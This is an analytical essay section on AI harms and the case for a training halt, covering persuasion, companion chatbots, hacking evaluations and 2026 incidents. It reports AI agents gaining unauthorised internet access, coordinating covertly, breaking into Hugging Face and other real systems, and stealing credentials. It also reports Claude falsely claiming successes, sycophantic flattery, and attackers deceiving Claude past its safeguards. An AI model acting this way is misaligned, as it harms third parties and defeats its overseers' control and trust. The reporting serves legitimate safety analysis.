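Companies have had rules on political use for some time. In January 2024, OpenAI announced that developers could not use its models to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying. The models do little to enforce such rules. In the first of the 2026 Yale experiments, the chatbots never refused to argue for the position they had been given, and in the second a Claude model refused once. Those conversations were about policies, not candidates, so a company might consider them acceptable. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot campaigned for a candidate, Kamala Harris, and moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her after about six minutes.

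Chatbots seem more likely to refuse when the purpose is plainly hostile. ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which OpenAI took as evidence of a large and sustained effort.

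Banned users can move to other models. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some switch to open-source models when its safeguards got in their way. In the clearest example, which involves surveillance rather than propaganda, Mali's government ended up running its system locally on other models. An influence operation that needs only short posts could switch at least as easily, because small models already write them well.

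Disclosure laws apply whichever model an operator uses. Since 2019, California has forbidden using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about what it is, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. But disclosure does not seem to make a chatbot less persuasive. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot present itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human, and found no difference in persuasion, either immediately or five weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another experiment in which labels on AI-written messages made no difference.

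These laws may still do some good. People in a paid study have a reason to keep talking, whereas a voter who learns that a stranger texting about an election is a machine might stop replying. That would reduce the number of conversations but not the effect of each one, and the experiments do not measure this reduction. But a disclosure rule is hard to enforce against a foreign government that is already hiding its identity.

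In the 2026 experiments, limiting the length and speed of replies removed the AI system's whole advantage over coached debaters, which suggests a more direct restriction. A messaging platform could apply such a limit to automated accounts without knowing which model they ran on. It would first need to identify the accounts, and operators could partly get around the limit by holding more conversations at once. Limiting a general chatbot would be harder, since long, quick answers are much of what people use it for, and limiting only political topics would require the company to decide what counts as political.

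## Companion chatbots and vulnerable users

A chatbot can also harm its user without anyone intending it. Some people seek comfort or friendship from apps designed for this (companion chatbots) or from general assistants such as ChatGPT. The chatbot may then encourage dependence, agree with delusions or respond badly to someone who is thinking of suicide. Developers often change how their chatbots respond, so a newer model might reduce this harm.

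### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, far too eager to please, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

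The fault came from post-training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, including whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

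OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and no test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI could fix the problem quickly, without training anything, because it controlled access to the model and had kept the old version.

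### What the lawsuits allege

The update was in use for only about four days, whereas several lawsuits against OpenAI describe months of conversation with ChatGPT. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. His parents sued in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement first (Fortune, 2025). They also allege Sam Altman brought forward GPT-4o's release in 2024 to compete with Google, leaving no time for proper safety testing (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

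OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that any harm came from Adam's misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

Other plaintiffs blame the model more directly. The suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, 23, alleges that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused his mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). In Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, lawyers for another family allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep track of past conversations, mirror users' emotions and ask follow-up questions to prolong use. California's courts are handling many of these suits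 together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs have not yet proved these allegations.

If the allegations are true, they give some support to the next-generation reply, because a newer model made things worse. A lawyer in three suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October says that the "AI arms race must be stopped". But the families mostly ask for restrictions on deployment. The Raines want OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent for minors and automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, want limits on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

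### How many users are at risk

Lawsuits show what may have happened to a few people but give little evidence of how common such harm is. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied more ordinary use. They asked 981 people with an average age of about 40 to talk with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

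On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so people whose lives were getting worse may have talked more.

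Participants spent only 5.3 minutes a day on average with the chatbot, and the heaviest user spent less than 28, so the study is poor evidence about a distressed teenager who talks to a chatbot late into the night. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined real use through automated classifiers run over more than 3 million conversations and a survey of some 4,000 users. Most of these users had fairly neutral or practical conversations, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

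OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users early in 2025, so 0.15% would be 600,000 people a week.

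These estimates are uncertain because the conversations are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.10% of users are in crisis, and that a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would report 0.19%, and more than half of the people it flagged would not be in crisis. The estimates do show that a small fault in how the model responds could affect a great many vulnerable people. They don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people in crisis would be in crisis without it.

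### Are more capable chatbots more absorbing?

If greater ability makes a chatbot harder to stop using, each new generation will probably increase dependence unless developers work against it. In the study by Fang and colleagues, people using text spent 4.4 minutes a day with the chatbot, those using the neutral voice 5.6 and those using the expressive voice 6.2. But among people who spent the same amount of time, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage faded with heavy use. Text conversations were also more emotional. People therefore spent longer with a more human-like chatbot without clearly becoming more attached to it. All the groups used GPT-4o, so the experiment did not test the effect of a more capable model.

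Other evidence suggests that personality matters more than ability. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people spent about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT. In September 2025, OpenAI tested a system that moved sensitive conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model partway through. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledging "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o, many of whom seem to have preferred the older model.

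Greater capability probably still plays a part, because a model that speaks naturally and makes good use of months of earlier conversations is a more convincing companion. But developers can add voice and memory to a model they already have, and can train a model to flatter without making it more capable. In the experiments on political persuasion, post-training and prompts could also matter more than model size.

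### Safer answers from later versions

OpenAI claims large improvements since GPT-4o. In an August 2025 blog post responding to the Raines' lawsuit, it said that GPT-5, released that month, gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October with help from more than 170 clinicians, and estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in actual use. Clinicians also compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on over 1,800 answers to difficult conversations, and an automated system compared it with the August version.

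| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | Acceptable answers, August GPT-5 (automated) | Acceptable answers, October GPT-5 (automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

All of these figures come from OpenAI, which wrote the guidelines, chose the test conversations and faced lawsuits on the subject. It deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the failure rates are much higher than in normal use. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

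The automated results may also overstate the new model's improvement. In the automated test, the share of unacceptable answers about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39% compared with an even older model. The two tests used different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to measure its progress, so the model probably improved most on what the automated test checks.

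The largest gains in the table came within a single generation, when new post-training improved GPT-5 in about two months. The original GPT-5 was a new flagship model, yet it gave acceptable answers in only 27% of the difficult conversations about psychosis and mania. A new generation may therefore be safer than the last, but this depends on whether its developer trains it to handle such conversations safely.

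A safer model also does not protect people who are still using the old one. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4o from its consumer app until 13 February 2026, about six months after GPT-5 came out, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The improvements may not have been enough either. Mathias Habib's parents allege that ChatGPT steered their son towards troubling ideas about life and death between January and April 2026, months after the October update, though LBCI's report does not name the model he used.

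### Limits on companion services

Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with the characters. The ban can work only if the company can tell who is under 18. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 243, has required providers of companion AI to block conversations about suicide and self-harm, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

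China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go much further. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. If a user seems dependent, the provider must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If it detects a threat to someone's life, it must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

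Before the rules took effect, large companies removed whole features. ByteDance told users of its chatbot Doubao, which has more than 300 million a month, that its custom agents would go offline on 15 July. These were chatbots with a fixed character that the company or its users had created, and they included tutors and assistants as well as companions. Alibaba announced a similar shutdown for Qwen in two steps, on 10 and 15 July, after which users would lose their earlier conversations (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). ByteDance's notice attributed Doubao's change to "product function adjustments", but the new rules are the likely reason, given the date.

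The largest fine under the rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for ByteDance. Regulators' power to order a provider to stop offering a service probably matters more. The companies removed more than the rules required, since the rules exempt education tools and work assistants that do not involve continuing emotional interaction.

Some users may also have moved elsewhere. Doubao's notice directed them to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. If that app checks ages and monitors users for signs of crisis, as the rules require, switching to it could still make people safer. Suddenly removing a companion may distress someone who depends on it, and the rules seem to address this only by requiring notice when a service closes.

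Rules for companion services may also miss people who were not looking for a companion. According to his family, Mathias Habib used ChatGPT for homework, hiking routes and classic cars before he began asking it about philosophy. A regulator could treat conversations like his as continuing emotional interaction, but the provider would have to notice that a general assistant had become a companion. A 2026 OpenAI update describes "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time.

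### What a halt would freeze

A strict halt on all training could keep a flawed model in service. If one had begun in September 2025, OpenAI could not have made its October update to GPT-5, and the August version would have remained ChatGPT's default. OpenAI could still have changed the model's instructions, added the parental controls it announced in September or gone back to an earlier version, as it did with GPT-4o. Those measures would have helped some users but would not have corrected how the model itself responds.

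Most proposals avoid this problem. The 2023 letter, for example, left developers free to keep improving existing systems. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 did affect the stage of training where developers make safety fixes, but only briefly.

A stricter halt could exempt safety fixes, but someone would have to decide what counts as one. OpenAI's updates usually combine many small changes, and each of the main changes in the April 2025 update had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI might honestly have described them as improvements for users. A workable exemption would have to make developers separate safety changes from the rest and have outsiders test the result before release, both for sycophancy and for how it responds to people in crisis.

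The effect of a halt also depends on when it begins and whether it covers post-training. An indefinite halt from March 2023 might have prevented GPT-4o, and with it the harm that many plaintiffs allege. But unless the halt covered post-training, OpenAI could still have added memory to GPT-4 and trained it to please users. A halt on pretraining alone would avoid having to define a safety fix, but if it had begun early in 2025, it would have allowed both the flattering update in April and the repairs in October.

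## Models with advanced hacking ability and their restricted release

Companion chatbots became safer in some updates and more harmful in others, but models' hacking ability has mostly increased. This is partly because developers want models that write and repair software well, and a model that can repair software can often find ways to break it. Hacking is the strongest evidence for the next-generation reply among the harms that don't require an AI takeover. But the same ability also helps people defend computer systems, so it is less obvious how to respond.

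### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company's network in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

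In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a gap this large in favour of the newer version would arise by chance nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally able. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

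The Last Ones begins after the attacker has got into the network. Nobody defends the network, it lacks the defensive software that companies often install, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year.

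Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell by how much. The set of tasks contains only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

### A harder network in December

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI planted no weaknesses in it. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

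On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, had never solved it. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, it took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

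This difference between generations is much clearer than the one on The Last Ones. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives reasons for caution. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions would behave differently. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though they had no passwords.

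AISI's results may understate the risk in other respects. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, and it expects that better tools or a bigger budget would improve the models' results.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

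Irregular, an AI security company, tested GPT-6 Astra separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% at avoiding detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This result matters because Zero Energy left out detection by security staff. Together, the tests are strong evidence that the ability to break in has grown quickly, but weak evidence about attacks on organisations that watch their networks closely.

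### Espionage with a released model

Attackers were already using AI before these models arrived. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying operation that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes the operation as the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI.

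The attackers had misled Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing. People made the main decisions at a few points and Claude did most of the rest, although it sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved. Most of these details come from Anthropic's own account. The company had mixed motives for publishing it, since the report was embarrassing but also advertised Claude's abilities.

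The operation took place in September 2025, when no model could finish The Last Ones. An imperfect model was enough because people guided it and could check its work. A training halt in 2026 would have come too late to prevent the campaign. But Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts, which it could not have done if they had used an open-weight model.

Attacks have continued. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that in the British case, millions of benefit recipients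 still could not use many online services on the fifth day.

These attacks are poor evidence of whether newer models make matters worse. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a well-written email to an almost automatic break-in, and the reports do not name the models involved. The British government had not yet said who was responsible.

### Who received the restricted models

According to Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and suggested that it was too dangerous to release. Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies. The aim was to give the model to organisations with a defensive purpose before anyone else had one like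 it.

The restriction applied only to Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similar jump in ability the same month and became the second model to finish The Last Ones. AISI first reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and later gave the figure as 3 of 10. So the members of Project Glasswing had little or no lead over OpenAI, though they may still have had one over criminals.

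Anthropic later widened access by releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, while still restricting Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to vetted organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity access programme, and then to paying ChatGPT users, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI ships GPT-6 Astra*. The public version refuses many requests for help with hacking, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November on similar terms. TRT Haber reports that users must pass additional checks for fuller access to its hacking abilities.

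OpenAI's arrangement gives many more people the model's other benefits, but it depends on the safeguards working. Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. At that rate, someone who tried 20 different prompts of that kind would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, one answer may be of little use, and OpenAI may notice the account before the twentieth try. Even so, such a refusal rate can slow a determined attacker much more reliably than it can stop one. Withholding the model, as Anthropic did in April, avoids this weakness, but only while no comparable model is available elsewhere.

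### How long a restriction lasts

A release restriction loses much of its value once someone publishes an open-weight model with similar abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long this takes by finding the older closed model that each new open-weight model matches. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

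Epoch AI has a similar estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that Epoch's index of hacking ability puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The table applies AISI's range of four to seven months to the restricted models.

| Closed model | Announced or released | Comparable open-weight model, if the gap holds |
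|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March to June 2027 |

Haigh likewise expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. On these figures, the protection Anthropic gained by withholding Mythos Preview may already have run out. But AISI warns that open-weight developers may not match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If these developers learn partly from closed models they can access, withholding a model might also lengthen the gap between closed and open-weight models. But theft of a closed model's weights would end that gap at once.

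The gap also depends on the task. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. Those two models were only one to two months older, so an attacker who needs help with routine work may have to wait much less than four months.

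If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about a third to a little over half as long as the best model can. But its lower cost may make up for some of that gap. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which got the least far. Researchers increasingly worry about such cheap models, according to CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026).

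### Repairing defences in the meantime

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. They can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have models as good. For this to work, someone has to find a flaw, the software's maker has to write and test a fix, and each customer has to install it.

Losses at each stage multiply. In an invented example, defenders find 60% of the serious flaws in a program before attackers get a similar model, the maker repairs 90% of those, and 70% of customers install the repairs in time. That removes only about 38% of the opportunities for attack (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7). If every customer installed the repairs, the figure would rise to 54%. If defenders instead found every flaw, it would reach 63%. The best use of a few extra months therefore depends on which stage is weakest. For a hospital with old equipment,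 that is probably installation.

There is some evidence of progress at the first stage. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said at a conference that the British government was finding flaws that "would have taken weeks or months to find", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. AISI also mentions that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws. Neither says how many of these flaws the owners then repaired, which would show whether the delay was useful.

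The NCSC's advice in December suggests that, nearly eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, many organisations had not taken basic precautions that do not depend on access to any restricted model. Haigh urged organisations to fix known weaknesses within hours instead of days, disconnect old systems that they cannot repair or monitor, and treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He said that none of this advice was new and that the necessary tools and standards already existed.

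Project Glasswing could help such organisations indirectly, since a fix to widely used software protects every customer that installs it. It can do less for badly configured networks. The Astra models got through Zero Energy even though AISI had not planted any weakness, and an attacker in a real network may find a combination of old software and careless settings that no single company is responsible for fixing.

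### The comparison with bug-finding tools

Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think society has already been through a similar change. For years, automated tools that anyone could download for free have found flaws in software better than any unaided person. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing and the security industry paid for much of the tools' development. Language models improve on these tools, but Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this improvement justifies extraordinary limits on AI companies when the earlier, larger one did not.

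When the internet spread, attackers briefly gained an advantage over defenders. Self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action on security might have reduced the harm in those years, and that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

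The main objection to their comparison is that the new models do much more than find flaws. An older tool typically lists possible faults, and a skilled person still has to work out which ones matter and what to do with them. AISI's simulations measure that later work too. In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. If a shortage of skilled people limited attacks, a model that replaces some of them could increase attacks in a way that the older tools did not.

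Deeper access also gives some defenders more of an advantage than others. A company that writes a program can examine all of it, which outsiders often cannot. But a hospital or local council did not write most of the software it runs, and may not have a full list of it. Its staff may know less about its network than an attacker could learn in a few days with a capable model.

Defenders can also automate skilled work. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. If a model can detect a break-in as quickly as another model can carry it out, defenders might regain their old advantage. Irregular's finding that Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection is mildly encouraging.

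The outcome probably depends on how quickly defenders adopt these tools, and Kapoor and Narayanan's view of jobs is a reason to doubt their view of misuse. If organisations adopt new abilities slowly and attackers do not have to wait for them, attackers will use each large advance for some time before most potential victims do. Defenders of older software had years to learn to use the bug-finding tools, whereas AISI's time horizons now double in months. The comparison with those tools is good evidence that defenders can come out ahead eventually, but weak evidence of how much damage attackers could do first.

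Kapoor and Narayanan propose spending much more on defence. They want AI-assisted testing and rewards for reporting flaws to reach schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies, and they call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's grants for cybersecurity important but insufficient. More spending would shorten the dangerous period, but the proposal does not cover what a government should do if the next model arrives before the money has been spent.

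### What a training halt would add

A halt delays the arrival of new hacking abilities. If it covered every developer, it could give defenders more time than any release restriction, which delays the spread of an ability that already exists. That advantage is less certain if only some developers stop.

The table shows a simple case in which the halt lasts a year, open-weight developers are six months behind closed developers, and attackers use only open-weight models. It measures a model's ability by when closed developers would have reached that ability without a halt, in months from the start of the halt.

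| After one year | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Defenders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | +12 | +6 | 6 months |
| Only closed developers halt | 0 | +6 | None |
| Everyone halts | 0 | −6 | 6 months |

If only the closed developers stop for a year, attackers end the year with the same model they would have had otherwise, and defenders no longer have a better one. If everyone stops, attackers end up with a model a year less advanced than they would have had, and defenders get that year to install patches.

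The middle row is probably too pessimistic. Open-weight developers might slow down once there was no stronger model to learn from, and closed developers could keep helping defenders with the models they had already trained. But the row shows why a halt by a few American companies would have doubtful value against hacking if Z.ai, DeepSeek and other developers did not join it. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that one discovery that made models cheaper to train could defeat limits that depend on a single bottleneck, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had improved defences in the meantime.

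Even if everyone halted training, hacking ability could still improve somewhat. AISI found that models got further through The Last Ones when they could use more computing power on each attempt, and they were still improving at the highest limit it allowed. Attackers could therefore get more out of existing models by using more computing power or building better tools around them. A halt limited to pretraining might allow even more improvement, because AISI's results for a newer version of Mythos Preview show that a developer can substantially improve a model without releasing a new one.

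A halt would also hurt defenders, because GPT-6 Astra may be finding software flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol would miss. Those flaws would exist even if no one had trained Astra, and an attacker with enough skill or money might find them anyway. Biological misuse is similar in that a few people could do great harm and delay gives others time to prepare, but software makers can send out a repair in days, and there is no equivalent for a disease.

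The case for a halt is strongest if the next generation is likely to be as large a step as the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra and defenders are far from ready for the present one. AISI sees no sign that the growth in hacking ability will slow, and the NCSC's warnings suggest that many organisations are not ready. But a restricted release deprives the public of much less and does not need every developer to agree, although it gives the rest of the world only a few months to prepare before an open-weight model catches up. A restricted release also does not prevent intrusions by a model that its developer is still testing, which a halt could prevent if it began early enough.

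## Harm done by unreleased models in 2026

In 2026, models belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers while the two companies were still training or testing them. None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test, and several did not notice the intrusion. These cases are exceptions to the premise of the mismatch argument, which is that harm arises when people and organisations use AI systems, mostly after release.

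### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious case was the intrusion into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, had a smaller role, but the agents involved ran inside the company with reduced safeguards.

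The damage happened during testing, but the behaviour behind it developed earlier, during reinforcement learning. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another and gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI later examined a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents shared data without permission more often as training went on. OpenAI also says in its technical report that it had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

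The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens. They found no tampering with the public models and datasets that the company hosts. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a statement by the company that the agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

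Fortune (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services, which it did not name. OpenAI's technical report suggests that the damage was limited and mainly affected individual customers of those services. OpenAI also had an outage in one internal service, and its agents took full control of one of its research clusters, but the company found no effect on its customers' data.

### Three organisations in Anthropic's tests

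OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, which later tested GPT-6 Astra, had provided the environments for the runs, which were hacking exercises. Anthropic's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the models connected.

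In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a third company's application. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected anything.

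All three models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Anthropic observed that only the newest, the research model, stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 carried on. Anthropic cautions that the three cases were not a controlled comparison, so this is only slight evidence that newer models behave better. At OpenAI, a new research model did more damage than GPT-5.6 Sol.

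### The Medicare portal and the September training run

On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicines. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes the task as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

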